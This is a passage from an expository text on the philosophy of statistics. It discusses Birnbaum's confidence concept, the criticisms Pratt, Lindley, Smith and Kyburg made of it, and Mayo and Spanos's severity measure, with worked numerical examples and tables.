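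If the evidence for the other locations were already conclusive, he might reverse his preference and choose either (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), for the chance of completing the map with conclusive evidence. Both preferences violate the mixture assumption. Since (0.05, 0.05) is the half-and-half mixture of the other two points, a researcher who is indifferent between those two should be indifferent between all three.

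Suppose the geneticist tosses a fair coin and uses (0, 0.1) if it lands heads and (0.1, 0) if it lands tails. If H0 is true, the probability of wrongly rejecting it is half of 0 plus half of 0.1, or 0.05, and beta is also 0.05. But the geneticist knows how the coin landed. Whichever hypothesis is true, the procedure gives conclusive evidence with probability 0.45 and weak evidence with probability 0.55. A single test with error probabilities (0.05, 0.05) never gives either, so the two procedures have the same error rates but provide different evidence. A manufacturer need not care about this difference, since withholding a batch has the same consequences whichever test led to the decision.

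Birnbaum points out that ignoring the difference leads to an absurdity. A geneticist who prefers both (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0) to (0.05, 0.05) should also prefer tossing a coin to choose between the first two. But that procedure has error probabilities (0.05, 0.05), so the geneticist would seem to prefer (0.05, 0.05) to itself. The mistake is to average the error probabilities as if "reject H0" meant the same thing whichever test produced it.

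### Does the example refute Savage?

The geneticist and statistician Cedric Smith thought both sides had missed the point. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, describes the argument as a kind of missionary effort by Savage to persuade followers of Neyman and Pearson that they already agreed with him. The argument's hidden premise is that the conviction a test produces depends only on alpha and beta. Birnbaum drops this premise when he takes account of which test the coin selected, so his conclusion does not surprise Smith.

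Smith illustrates this with a college that has separate common rooms for men and women. In corridor A, a left turn leads only to the women's room, and a right turn leads to the rest of the college. In corridor B, a right turn leads only to the men's room. An observer who wants to know a lecturer's sex could toss a coin to choose which corridor to watch. If the observer reports only "turned left", the coin toss has made the observation less informative, but no information is lost if the report also names the corridor.

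Smith seems right. We could describe each test by all the reports it can produce and assign a value to each report. Tossing a coin between two tests would then be worth the average of the two, as the mixture assumption requires, and Birnbaum's geneticist would satisfy it. The example instead refutes the idea that a point in the square captures everything that matters about a test. This defeats the Lindley-Savage argument as Birnbaum states it, but not Savage's general theory, which does not begin with alpha and beta. Lindley agreed with Smith that the argument was irrelevant and preferred the general theory for this reason.

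The philosopher Henry Kyburg tried to rescue the argument with "epistemic utilities", an idea that Isaac Levi had developed, in which accepting a true hypothesis has a value of its own. Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, sets the loss from each mistaken conclusion at one unit. The expected losses then equal the error probabilities, and Birnbaum's preferences still violate the mixture assumption. Kyburg concludes that expected epistemic utility does not help in choosing between two hypotheses. But he counts only mistakes and assigns no value to the strength of the evidence, which is what the geneticist cares about.

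Kyburg also notes that a researcher could hide the result of the coin toss and learn only that the mixed procedure had rejected H0, with the report (reject H0 for H1, 0.05, 0.05). He cannot see what scientific purpose this would serve.

Lindley turns the coin against Birnbaum. Suppose a measurement can be 0, 1 or 2, with these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If H0 is true | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
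| If H1 is true | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Rejecting H0 when the measurement is 1 or 2 gives a test with error probabilities (0.1, 0), and rejecting only when it is 2 gives (0, 0.1). To get (0.05, 0.05), the researcher has to toss a coin whenever the measurement is 1. The geneticist who wants guaranteed strong evidence would prefer this last test. But a measurement of 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it favors neither, and any "strong evidence" reported in that case would come only from the coin toss.

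Birnbaum could reply that he refuses randomised tests, and that his geneticist was choosing between different experiments. In Kyburg's example of such a choice, an insect can breed only once, and the researcher must choose which of three strains to cross it with. Each cross gives a test with one of Birnbaum's three pairs of error probabilities. This is a fair reply, but in making it Birnbaum would concede that we cannot judge a test by its alpha and beta without knowing the experiment behind them.

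### What remains of the case for standard tests

Pratt, who admitted to seeing the matter through "Bayes-colored glasses", was willing to suppose that Birnbaum had answered Lindley and Savage, but he thought the answer seriously weakened the case for standard tests. Lindley and Savage had worked within the framework that Neyman and Pearson chose, in which a test ends in a decision. If that framework does not fit research, their argument fails, but so does Neyman and Pearson's justification for the tests that researchers use. Bayesian methods have other arguments in their favour, but standard tests, in Pratt's view, would return to the "chaos" of the 1920s, with no generally accepted basis for choosing a test statistic or deciding what to condition on.

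Pratt also asks why the probability of rejection should matter so much if no one is rejecting anything. Researchers could instead report the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis, which he considers just as objective. He still finds Birnbaum's 1962 argument for the likelihood principle convincing and complains that Birnbaum never explained what was wrong with it.

Pratt is partly right. Neyman and Pearson's proof that likelihood-ratio tests have the smallest beta for a given alpha does not depend on what "reject" means, and Birnbaum thinks small error probabilities are a sensible aim under either interpretation. He also points out that scientists had read tests as evidence since 1710, so their practice did not begin with Neyman's theory of behaviour. But Neyman's behavioural explanation of why error probabilities matter does not apply to the evidential interpretation, and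 Birnbaum offers only examples in its place.

Neyman (1977) was still defending the behavioural explanation in the same issue of *Synthese*. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* replies to the complaint that error rates make sense only for someone who tests the same hypothesis many times. Neyman imagines the sequence of all tests carried out in fields from astronomy to road traffic, each with its own hypothesis and alpha. Over this sequence, the frequency of wrongly rejecting true hypotheses will be close to the average of the alphas. This connects the alpha of a geneticist's single test to actual frequencies, which Birnbaum's appeal to a hypothetical series does not do, but the alpha still does not measure how strong the evidence from that one study is.

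### What 0.06 and 0.08 can hide

Pratt's main criticism concerns the first of Birnbaum's graded examples, (reject H0 for H1, 0.06, 0.08), which Birnbaum called strong evidence for H1. Pratt asks whether the researcher fixed these numbers in advance or calculated them from the result. If they were calculated from the result, they are observed tail areas. The 0.06 is then the p-value, and the 0.08 is the probability under H1 of a result at least as far towards H0 as the one observed.

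Suppose they are observed tail areas and the result x comes from N(0,1) under H0 and from N(2.96,1) under H1. Then x must be 1.555. This is only just past 1.48, the halfway point between the means, and the likelihood ratio in favour of H1 is

exp(2.96 × 1.555 − 2.96²/2) ≈ 1.25.

Almost no one would call that strong evidence.

If the researcher fixed the numbers in advance, the cut-off is 1.555, and the report omits how far beyond it the result fell. A result of 1.56 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.27 and a result of 4 has one of about 1,700, but both lead to the same report. Someone who hears only that the test rejected H0 can use 0.92/0.06, or about 15, as the likelihood ratio, but the researcher has seen x and knows more. If H0 is true, about three quarters of rejections have a likelihood ratio below 8 when it is calculated from x, compared with about 15% if H1 is true. The report therefore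 omits the information that would best help a reader recognise a false rejection.

Pratt calls a concept of evidence inadequate if it fails to distinguish evidence of very different strengths. Moving the cut-off does not solve this problem. In his example, which uses the same distributions as the chemist's meter, a cut-off of 2.33 gives an alpha of 0.01 and a beta of 0.25, and every rejection has a likelihood ratio of at least 12. But readings of −1 and 2.2 both fall below the cut-off and get the same report, although the first favours clean water by about 1,800 to 1 and the second favours contamination by about 8 to 1.

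Lindley's version of the objection undermines the geneticist's guarantee. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if H0 is true, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 if H1 is true. Rejecting H0 when x is above 0.95 gives a test with error probabilities (0.05, 0.05). Birnbaum valued such a test because it was sure to yield strong evidence. The report is the same whether x is 1.01 or 0.99, but the first value makes H0 impossible, while the second fits both hypotheses equally well and is therefore worthless as evidence.

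Savage had described the general problem in a 1959 lecture as confusing the precision expected before an experiment with the precision actually obtained. In one of his examples, readings are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 1, and we want to find the middle of the range. With 100 readings, the largest and smallest are usually almost 1 apart, which fixes the middle to within about 0.02. But if all 100 happen to fall between 2.4 and 2.6, the middle could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.9. The method is still excellent on average, but the researcher can see from the data that this sample was unlucky.

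Pratt shows that observed tail areas, which Birnbaum could have used instead, are also difficult to interpret. Suppose x is 1.645, which gives a tail area of 0.05 under H0. If the mean under H1 is 2, the tail area under H1 is 0.36 and the data favour H1 by 3.6 to 1. If the mean under H1 is 4, that tail area falls to 0.009 and the data favour H0 by about 4 to 1. A small beta makes a test powerful, but a small observed tail area under H1 counts against H1. Among results that are only just significant, those from more powerful tests are therefore weaker evidence against H0.

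Very different pairs of observed tail areas can also have the same likelihood ratio. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the pairs (0.10, 0.31), (0.05, 0.13) and (0.01, 0.022) all correspond to a ratio of about 2. Without the assumption of normal distributions, the likelihood ratio for the pair (0.06, 0.08) could be anywhere from about 15 to 1 in favour of H1 to nearly 12 to 1 in favour of H0.

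### Pratt's reduction to absurdity

Pratt also argues separately that alpha and beta alone cannot express the evidence. He expected many readers to reject this argument and did not base his other criticisms on it. The argument uses measurements that can be 0, 1 or 2, like Lindley's, together with a random number u between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the hypotheses.

In experiment A, the measurement is always 1 if H1 is true. If H0 is true, it is 1 with probability 1/8 and otherwise 0. A measurement of 1 therefore favours H1 by 8 to 1. Suppose we add to the measurement an independent random number u, uniform between 0 and 1. The observed tail areas under H0 and H1 for a measurement of 1 are then ((1 − u)/8, u), which gives (0.1, 0.2) when u is 0.2 and (0.05, 0.6) when u is 0.6. Since u is irrelevant to the hypotheses, both pairs must represent the same evidence.

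In experiment B, if H0 is true, the measurement is 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. If H1 is true, it is 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 2. A measurement of 1 now favours H0 by 2 to 1, and the tail areas are ((1 − u)/2, u/4). When u is 0.8 they are (0.1, 0.2) again, and when u is 0.2 they are (0.4, 0.05).

If a pair represents the same evidence in every experiment, then (0.05, 0.6) is equivalent to (0.1, 0.2), which is equivalent to (0.4, 0.05). Pratt shows that chains like this connect any two pairs that each add up to less than 1, so all such pairs would represent the same evidence. The example above is already contradictory, because (0.1, 0.2) describes both a result that favours H1 by 8 to 1 and another that favours H0 by 2 to 1.

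Birnbaum could treat u as he treated the geneticist's coin, and interpret each result by the test that u selected. This would block the chain, because he would no longer average over the values of u. But his report on the same measurement of 1 would then depend on which test u selected.

### Which objections the confidence concept survives

(Conf) survives most of these objections because it is only a necessary condition. It does not imply that alpha and beta measure the strength of a particular result, so Pratt's reduction to absurdity and his 1.25 example do not refute it. It also does not require anyone to treat "reject H0" as an action. The objections do refute Birnbaum's graded reports as a general measure of evidence.

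The 1.25 example does show how little (Conf) excludes. A researcher who calls every result above 1.555 strong evidence for H1 satisfies it, since such results have probability 0.06 under H0 and 0.92 under H1, although some of them are nearly neutral. Pratt's adequacy requirement rules out this practice, and we can impose both conditions. A chemist who calls evidence strong only when the likelihood ratio is at least 8, and reports the ratio, satisfies both.

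Smith gives error statisticians a reason to accept this use of the ratio. He imagines a statistician, Stella, who may use any method she likes on a long series of comparable problems, each with two simple hypotheses. Suppose she draws the conclusion more favourable to H0 from one group of results, and the less favourable conclusion from another group with higher likelihood ratios for H0. If she swapped the conclusions for equal numbers of results from each group, she would more often reach the conclusion that suits the truth, whichever hypothesis is true. Her conclusions should therefore follow the order of the likelihood ratios. This is an argument about long-run success, the kind that frequentists accept, but it does not determine which ratios count as strong.

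Pratt also objected that (Conf) "already assumes far too much", since it presupposes that we should judge evidence by how often it misleads. With two simple hypotheses, Bayesians like Pratt can accept this assumption with little difficulty. Lindley shows that if the prior odds are even, a Bayesian who counts posterior odds above 100 to 1 as strong evidence for H1 will find such evidence with probability below 0.01 when H0 is true. If the prior odds are 50 to 1 in favour of H1, the bound is only 1/2, so a Bayesian with extreme priors could violate (Conf).

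The assumption matters more when there are many alternatives, as in the example of the trick deck, where a likelihoodist can always find strong evidence against a true hypothesis. Birnbaum offers no argument there that would force a Bayesian or a likelihoodist to accept his requirement. An error statistician who does accept it still has to explain what one particular result shows. Mayo, in *Distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (Error Statistics, 2015), agrees that the weakness of Neyman's error probabilities is that he fixed them before seeing the data. She proposes severity as the remedy.

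## Severity: how Mayo and Spanos measure what a test has shown

Mayo and Spanos introduce severity with the example of a difficult examination. If students who had not learned most of the material would almost never get a very high mark, such a mark is good evidence that a student has learned it. The same mark in an examination that nearly everyone finds easy would be poor evidence. Severity uses the error probabilities of Neyman and Pearson but applies them to the result that actually occurred and to one particular claim.

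### The two conditions

On their definition, a claim H passes a severe test T with data x0 if it meets two conditions:

- (S-1) x0 agrees with H.
- (S-2) With very high probability, T would have produced a result that agrees less well with H than x0 does, if H were false.

The high mark agrees with the claim that the student has learned the material, so S-1 holds for both examinations. S-2 holds only for the difficult examination, because a student who had not learned the material would very probably have got a lower mark on it.

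Mayo and Spanos write the severity with which a claim H passes a test T with result x0 as SEV(T, x0, H), because it depends on all three. For example, a school algebra exam on which a student scores 95% may be a severe test of the claim that she can solve equations but a weak test of the claim that she could do research in algebra.

The probability in S-2 is the probability of the results the test could produce, calculated on the assumption that H is false. So although severity runs from 0 to 1, it is not the probability that H is true. The difference is clearest when a test is useless. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, imagine weighing a man, George, before and after a stay in Paris. Suppose his only scale is stuck. The claim that he has gained no weight agrees with the readings, but the scale would have given the same readings if he had gained ten pounds, so the claim fails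 S-2. The claim that he has gained weight does not agree with the readings, so it fails S-1. The weighing is a poor test of both claims, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1.

The stuck scale also illustrates the weak severity principle, on which data are not good evidence for a claim if the test had very little chance of showing the claim to be false even if it was. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, calls such cases "bad evidence, no test", and she expects everyone to accept the principle. Under the strong principle, data are also good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. Suppose that George uses several working scales, all of which respond when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound, and none shows a change after Paris. On the strong principle, this is good evidence that he has gained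 less than a small amount, such as half a pound.

The example also answers the question Birnbaum left open, why the error rate of a method should matter to a single result. Mayo and Spanos think we trust the conclusion because, if George had gained half a pound, at least one of these scales would have shown it. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all worked for the potato and failed only for George. Mayo and Spanos do not think the real reason is that people who always reason this way about weight will seldom be wrong, or that a method that seldom errs has probably not erred this time. The error probabilities describe what the scales can detect, which is relevant to this weighing even if no one ever repeats it.

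This reasoning is more convincing than an appeal to the long run, but George's case is easy because it involves several independent instruments that have just passed a check. In a single statistical test, the same reasoning depends on a model of how the readings vary.

### What the idea owes to Popper

The word "severity" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that science advances through bold conjectures and serious attempts to refute them. He thought observations support a theory only if they test it severely. He called a theory that survives such tests "corroborated", but denied that surviving them made it probable. Mayo keeps all of this, and uses "severely tested" much as Popper used "corroborated".

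Mayo thinks, however, that Popper never defined severity adequately. In a letter to her, he said that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it entails a result that no existing hypothesis had predicted. The philosopher John Worrall had already shown in 1978 that this definition is flawed, because once one hypothesis predicts a result, no later hypothesis that also predicts it can pass a severe test on it. Mayo requires only that the result agree with the hypothesis, and she replaces the demand for novelty with S-2.

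Popper also refused to call his method reliable. He regarded corroboration as a report on how a theory had fared so far, which gave no reason to rely on the theory in future. Mayo argues that this refusal undermines his account, because a severe test is one that would probably have exposed a false claim, and calling a test severe is therefore a statement about its reliability.

Neyman and Pearson's theory could have filled the gap, because a statistical model lets us calculate how often a test will reject a false hypothesis. But Popper and Neyman took little notice of each other. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, report that Neyman appears never to have referred to Popper in his writings, and that Popper's few references to Neyman are hardly relevant. Popper wrote to Mayo that he regretted not having studied statistics.

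Mayo began to publish on severity in 1983 and gave it a book-length treatment in 1996. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of that book, condenses her criterion into a formula:

severity = P(d(T(not-H), H) > d(e, H)).

Here e is the actual evidence, d measures how badly evidence fits H, and T(not-H) is the evidence that the test would produce if H were false. The reviewer admits to first mistaking severity for the power of the test. This is an easy mistake, and the test that Mayo and Spanos worked through in 2006 shows where the two differ.

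### When a test does not reject H0

Suppose that the concentration of lead in people's blood follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and an unknown mean, mu. We test H0, that mu is at most 12, against H1, that mu is greater than 12, by measuring 100 people chosen at random and calculating the sample mean. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the sample mean, is 2/√100 = 0.2. With an alpha of 0.025, the test rejects H0 if the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors above 12, or about 12.4. Suppose also that an excess of 0.2 over 12 would matter to public health, so we want to know whether mu is above 12.2.

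A sample mean of 12.3 does not reject H0. Concluding from this that mu is at most 12 is what Mayo and Spanos call a fallacy of acceptance, because the test may have had little chance of detecting a mean somewhat above 12. People are most tempted by this fallacy when they hope H0 is true, for example when H0 is that a chemical adds no risk.

Neyman guarded against this mistake by asking for the power of a test that had failed to reject H0. In a 1955 reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he called it "a little rash" to regard such a failure as confirming the hypothesis. If the test had little chance of detecting a discrepancy that matters, its failure to do so confirms nothing, but he thought the situation would be "radically different" if the power were above 0.95. In 1957 he complained that Fisher's move from a large p-value to accepting a hypothesis was "much too automatic". Mayo and Spanos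 know of only three articles in which Neyman uses power to interpret a result after the data are in, and standard accounts of his theory leave this use out.

In the lead test, the power to detect a mean of 12.2 is

P(sample mean > 12.392; mu = 12.2) = P(Z > 0.96) = 0.17,

where Z is a standard normal variable and the semicolon means "calculated on the assumption that". To reach a power of 0.9 at 12.2, we would need about 1,050 people instead of 100. By Neyman's standard, then, no failure to reject H0 in this test is good evidence that mu is at most 12.2. The most we could say is that mu is at most about 12.72, where the power reaches 0.95.

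But this is too coarse, because power depends on the cut-off and not on the result. Power is the same whether the sample mean is 12.39, which is almost large enough to reject H0, or 11.8, which is one standard error below 12. Mayo and Spanos therefore replace the cut-off with the observed mean, x̄.

To derive their formula, take the claim that mu is at most m, where m can be any number. Larger sample means agree less well with this claim. If the claim is false, mu is greater than m, and the probability of a sample mean above x̄ is then greater than it would be if mu were exactly m. The probability at m is therefore the lowest that S-2 could give, and it serves as the severity:

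SEV(mu ≤ m) = P(sample mean > x̄; mu = m) = P(Z > (x̄ − m)/0.2).

Suppose the sample mean is 12.3, and someone Mayo and Spanos call Ms Rosy concludes that mu is at most 12.1. The severity of her claim is P(Z > 1), or 0.16. If mu were 12.1, the sample mean would be 12.3 or less 84% of the time, so she has no good ground for ruling out values just above 12.1. With the same sample mean, the claim that mu is at most 13 has a severity of P(Z > −3.5), or 0.9998.

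If the sample mean is 11.8, the claim that mu is at most 12.2 has severity P(Z > −2) = 0.977, although the power at 12.2 is only 0.17. The table gives more cases.

| Sample mean | SEV(mu ≤ 12.1) | SEV(mu ≤ 12.2) | SEV(mu ≤ 12.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.99997 |
| 12.1 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.994 |
| 12.3 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.933 |
| 12.39 | 0.074 | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| Power at the same value of mu | 0.072 | 0.169 | 0.851 |

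When the result falls just short of the cut-off, the severity of "mu is at most m" is almost the same as the test's power at m. Results further below the cut-off give higher severity, so the power at m is the lowest severity the claim can have when the test does not reject H0. A researcher who plans a test with high power can therefore be sure that a failure to reject will be informative. A weak test may still happen to give an informative result, as with the sample mean of 11.8.

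We can also fix the severity and solve for the claim. With a severity of 0.95, we can infer that mu is at most 12.63 from a sample mean of 12.3, and at most 12.43 from a sample mean of 12.1.

### When a test rejects H0

Fallacies of rejection come in two forms. One is to treat a significant result as support for a theory that would explain it. The psychologist Paul Meehl described researchers who take a result significant at the 0.001 level to give their theory support of about 0.999. But we cannot tell from a mean lead concentration above 12 whether the lead came from pipes, paint or petrol. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, after reading Meehl, wondered whether the main function of statistics in the social sciences was to produce "phony corroborations". Severity rules out the inference from a significant result to the theory because the test would have given the same result if the theory were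 false and something else had raised the mean.

The other form is to treat a significant result as evidence of a large effect. Here the formula for severity follows from the same reasoning as before, with the directions reversed. Smaller sample means agree less well with the claim that mu is greater than m. If the claim is false, mu is at most m, and a smaller sample mean is least probable when mu is exactly m. So

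SEV(mu > m) = P(sample mean ≤ x̄; mu = m) = P(Z ≤ (x̄ − m)/0.2).

A sample mean of 12.6 is 3 standard errors above 12, so the test rejects H0. The severity of the claim that mu is greater than 12.2 is then P(Z ≤ 2), or 0.977. If the sample mean is 12.4, the test only just rejects H0, and the severity of that claim falls to 0.841.

| Sample mean | SEV(mu > 12) | SEV(mu > 12.2) | SEV(mu > 12.5) | SEV(mu > 12.8) |
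|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.309 | 0.023 |
| 12.6 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.691 | 0.159 |
| 13.0 | 0.9999997 | 0.99997 | 0.994 | 0.841 |
| 1 − power at the same value of mu | 0.975 | 0.831 | 0.295 | 0.021 |

Confusing severity with power does the most harm here, because it makes a rejection look like strong evidence of any mean the test had high power to detect. The power of the test at 12.8 is 0.98. But if the sample mean is 12.4, the severity of the claim that mu is greater than 12.8 is only 0.023, because a mu of 12.8 would almost always have produced a sample mean above 12.4. Mayo and Spanos compare the test to a fishing net. A finer mesh can catch smaller fish, so a catch in a net that holds one-inch guppies is no evidence of a nine-inch fish.

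They also use severity to answer the charge that the verdict of a test depends on which hypothesis we call H0. Suppose the two hypotheses are that mu is 12 and that mu is 12.8, and the sample mean is 12.4, two standard errors from each. If H0 is 12, the test rejects it in favour of 12.8, and if H0 is 12.8, the test rejects it in favour of 12. Mayo and Spanos reply that the result is good evidence both that mu is greater than 12 and that it is less than 12.8. These claims are compatible, and each has a severity of 0.977.

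This reply works because mu can lie between the two values. The chemist whose more sensitive meter read 2 had only two possibilities, 0 and 4, so "greater than 0" could only mean 4, and the contradiction would remain. Mayo and Spanos can reply that they do not accept such pairs of hypotheses as proper tests, but then severity does not solve the problem in the simple case Birnbaum studied.

### The same significance level in larger samples

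If mu is even slightly above 12, a test with a large enough sample will almost certainly reject H0, so critics often complain that significance tests can make trivial differences look important. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito documented the opposite mistake among psychologists, who treated a result at a given significance level as stronger evidence against H0 if the sample was larger.

Mayo and Spanos compare results that are all exactly 1.96 standard errors above 12. The table gives recalculated severities for these results and adds one from a much larger sample. The caption of their graph gives the claim as mu > 12.1, but the numbers fit mu > 12.2. The last column gives the highest m for which the claim mu > m has a severity of 0.95.

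| People measured | Standard error | Sample mean | SEV(mu > 12.2) | Power at 12.2 | Highest m with severity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 12.784 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 12.13 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 12.392 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 12.06 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.196 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 12.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 12.039 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 12.006 |

All four results have the same p-value, 0.025, and give the claim that mu is greater than 12 the same severity, 0.975. They differ in how far above 12 we can infer mu to be. With 25 people, the sample mean must be well above 12 to be significant, so it supports a larger excess, whereas with 10,000 people a significant result can come from an excess too small to matter.

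This does not make small samples better. If mu really were 12.2, the test with 25 people would detect it only 7% of the time. A large sample also gives a more precise estimate. The table shows only results that barely reach significance.

Some statisticians recommend a stricter alpha for larger samples. Many Bayesians go further and hold that a just-significant result in a very large sample can favour H0. Mayo and Spanos prefer to keep alpha unchanged and report how large an excess the result supports.

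### Severity, p-values and confidence intervals

When the test rejects H0, the severity of the claim that mu is greater than 12 is 1 minus the p-value. For other values of m, the severity of "mu is greater than m" is 1 minus the p-value from testing the null hypothesis that mu is at most m. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo says that assessing a rejection this way is equivalent to calculating p-values for several discrepancies from H0.

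So the arithmetic is not new, but Mayo adds a rule for using it. Researchers should report which claims a result supports and at least one that it does not. For a test like this one, a good choice of unsupported claim is that mu is greater than the observed mean, which always has a severity of 0.5. If mu were equal to that observed value, anyone who made the claim whenever a test produced a mean at least that high would be wrong half the time.

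The severities also show why a single cut-off for the p-value discards information. A sample mean of 12.2 has a p-value of 0.16, so we do not reject H0. But the severity of the claim that mu is greater than 12.1 is 0.69, which is not high, but we would not want to ignore it if an excess of 0.1 were dangerous.

Confidence intervals are another common remedy for the coarseness of tests. If the sample mean is 12.4, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 12.0 to 12.8, which gives some idea of the size of the excess. Mayo and Spanos object that the interval does not distinguish among the values inside it. The value 12.5 lies in the interval, but the severity of the claim that mu is greater than 12.5 is only 0.309. The interval contains the values that a test would not reject, and treating it as evidence for each of them repeats the fallacy of acceptance.

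The objection is fair when applied to the habit of reporting one interval at one level. It is less damaging to confidence intervals in general, because we can calculate them at any level. With a sample mean of 12.4, "mu is greater than 12.5" is the one-sided interval with a confidence level of 30.9%, which is also its severity. A researcher who reported one-sided intervals at many levels would give readers every severity in the table. The value 12.5 fits the data very well, since it is only half a standard error from the sample mean, but the test is a poor check on whether mu is greater than 12.5.

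Neyman uses the confidence level to describe the method, whereas Mayo and Spanos use the same number to say how well this sample has tested the claim that mu is above the lower limit.

### The principle of frequentist evidence

In the same year as the lead example, Mayo and the statistician David Cox, whose two instruments had inspired Birnbaum's conditionality principle, stated a general rule that does not mention severity. Mayo and Cox start from Fisher's significance tests instead of Neyman's, with no cut-off fixed in advance. Their frequentist principle of evidence, FEV, has two parts:

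- FEV(i): Data are strong evidence against H0 if and only if, were H0 a correct description of how the data arose, a less discordant result would have occurred with high probability.
- FEV(ii): A moderate p-value is evidence that a discrepancy of size δ from H0 is absent only if, were such a discrepancy present, the test would with high probability have given a smaller p-value.

Under FEV(i), a small p-value is evidence against H0. A sample mean of 12.6 in the lead test has a p-value of 0.0013, so a less discordant result would have occurred with probability 0.9987 if mu were 12. Mayo and Cox add that a small p-value can also mean that the test is faulty, for instance because the readings were not independent, or that something very improbable has happened.

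FEV(ii) covers results that are not significant. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) explains that these results need a separate rule because data incompatible with H0 count against it, but data merely compatible with H0 need not support it. For a sample mean of 11.8 and a δ of 0.2, the probability of a smaller p-value is 0.977, which is the severity we calculated for the claim that mu is at most 12.2. As worded, FEV(ii) gives only a necessary condition for evidence that a discrepancy is absent. But Mayo and Cox also treat a probability near 1 as good evidence, which makes the condition sufficient too. Severity works the same way in the 2006 example.

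What we can conclude also depends on the role of H0. A test of whether a straight line fits some data may use a curve as the alternative. Rejecting the line is evidence that it does not fit, but not that this curve does, since many other curves might have led to the same rejection. In other cases H0 comes from a theory. Physics suggests that the fields around power lines carry too little energy to break molecular bonds and so should not cause cancer. If researchers expose one group of mice to such a field and find no more cancer than in an unexposed group, FEV(ii) allows us to rule out increases that the experiment would very probably have detected. Mayo and Cox think that such a result also adds some support to the theory, especially if the experiment was sensitive enough to exclude large effects.

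In *How to Do All N-P Tests Do (and More) While a Member*, a section of her book, Mayo (2018) makes the principle slightly more cautious. She now calls a small p-value only an "indication" until the researcher has checked how the data and hypotheses were chosen and whether the model holds. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of an earlier book that includes the paper with Cox, objects that the principle takes one model to be exactly true. Mayo also gives a rough idea of low severity. A result is poor evidence that mu is greater than m if a result at least as large would have a probability of more than about 0.3 even with mu no greater than m. Neither she nor Spanos sets a level above which severity counts as high. They recommend reporting several claims with their severities.

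FEV conflicts with the likelihood principle because it depends on how probable other results would have been. Of the two researchers who each got nine heads and three tails, the one who planned to stop at the third tail has somewhat stronger evidence against a fair coin under FEV(i). In 2014 Mayo stated FEV in a more general form, that inference from data requires considering the relevant error probabilities, and presented this as what Birnbaum had given up the likelihood principle for.

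## The confidence concept and severity compared

Mayo describes severity as her "twist" on Birnbaum's general idea. Both make the probability of being misled part of what evidence is. (Conf) is a requirement on a whole concept of evidence, which should rarely yield strong evidence for H1 when H0 is true and should do so much more often when H1 is true. Severity is a number assigned to one claim, given one test and one result.

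| | (Conf) | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | a concept of evidence | a claim, with a test and a result |
| Error probabilities | pre-data | post-data |
| Hypotheses | two simple ones | a claim and its denial, which together cover the model |
| Outcome | satisfied or not | a number from 0 to 1 for each claim |
| Enough for good evidence? | no, only necessary | yes, if severity is high |

### Before and after the data

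Mayo credits Birnbaum with "a valuable shift of perspective", from looking for a fixed logical relation between data and hypotheses to treating a method's error probabilities as a guide to how far we may trust an inference from it. She calls (Conf) sketchy and thinks it needs to go beyond pre-data error probabilities and beyond two hypotheses. She doesn't think it depends on Birnbaum's interpretation of error probabilities as propensities.

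Mayo (2024) holds that a claim is unwarranted unless someone has made a fair effort to find and rule out the ways it could be wrong. She contrasts this with the performance view, on which a claim is unwarranted unless it comes from a method with low long-run error. In the comments under Error Statistics' *Midnight With Birnbaum (Happy New Year 2016)* (2016), she says that Birnbaum left (Conf) "too performance oriented", since silly methods can also perform well in the long run.

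Jinn, whose thesis Mayo supervised, argues that (Conf) is inadequate for this reason. Her example uses 25 readings with a standard deviation of 1 to test H0, that their mean mu is 0, against larger values. The test rejects H0 if the sample mean is above 0.4, which keeps alpha below 0.03. The claim that mu is at most 0.6 has a severity of 0.84 if the sample mean is exactly 0.4, and 0.9987 if it is 0. The beta at 0.6 is 0.16 in both cases, so Birnbaum's report is the same. Jinn thinks he would call the evidence weak both times, because he called a report with a beta of 0.2 weak.

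The comparison is not quite fair, because Birnbaum's report is about support for a mean of 0 over a mean of 0.6, and Jinn assesses a different claim. But the problem looks worse for the question Birnbaum does address, because his report is the same for two results that favour opposite hypotheses. A sample mean of 0.4 favours 0.6 over 0 by about 4.5 to 1, and a sample mean of 0 favours 0 over 0.6 by 90 to 1.

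Jinn also proposes, as a general standard, that a genuine principle of evidence should give concrete guidance on using error probabilities to judge whether a test could have exposed the relevant errors. By this standard, the likelihood principle is not a principle of evidence. This argument will not persuade a likelihoodist, because the standard assumes that evidence depends on error probabilities. The argument has more force against (Conf), because Birnbaum shared that assumption but offered little guidance on particular results.

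Mayo and Spanos are right that (Conf) is a pre-data notion, but Birnbaum also had a post-data tool available. His 1977 paper lists "nested confidence regions", intervals at several confidence levels placed one inside another, among the ways to apply the confidence concept, and cites his own work on them from 1961. A full set of one-sided intervals gives every severity for a test like the one on lead in blood. Birnbaum graded his examples by alpha and beta instead. Mayo makes the same connection between intervals and severity in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, a chapter of her 2018 book, and criticizes the habit of fixing the confidence level at 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99.

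### Severity satisfies (Conf)

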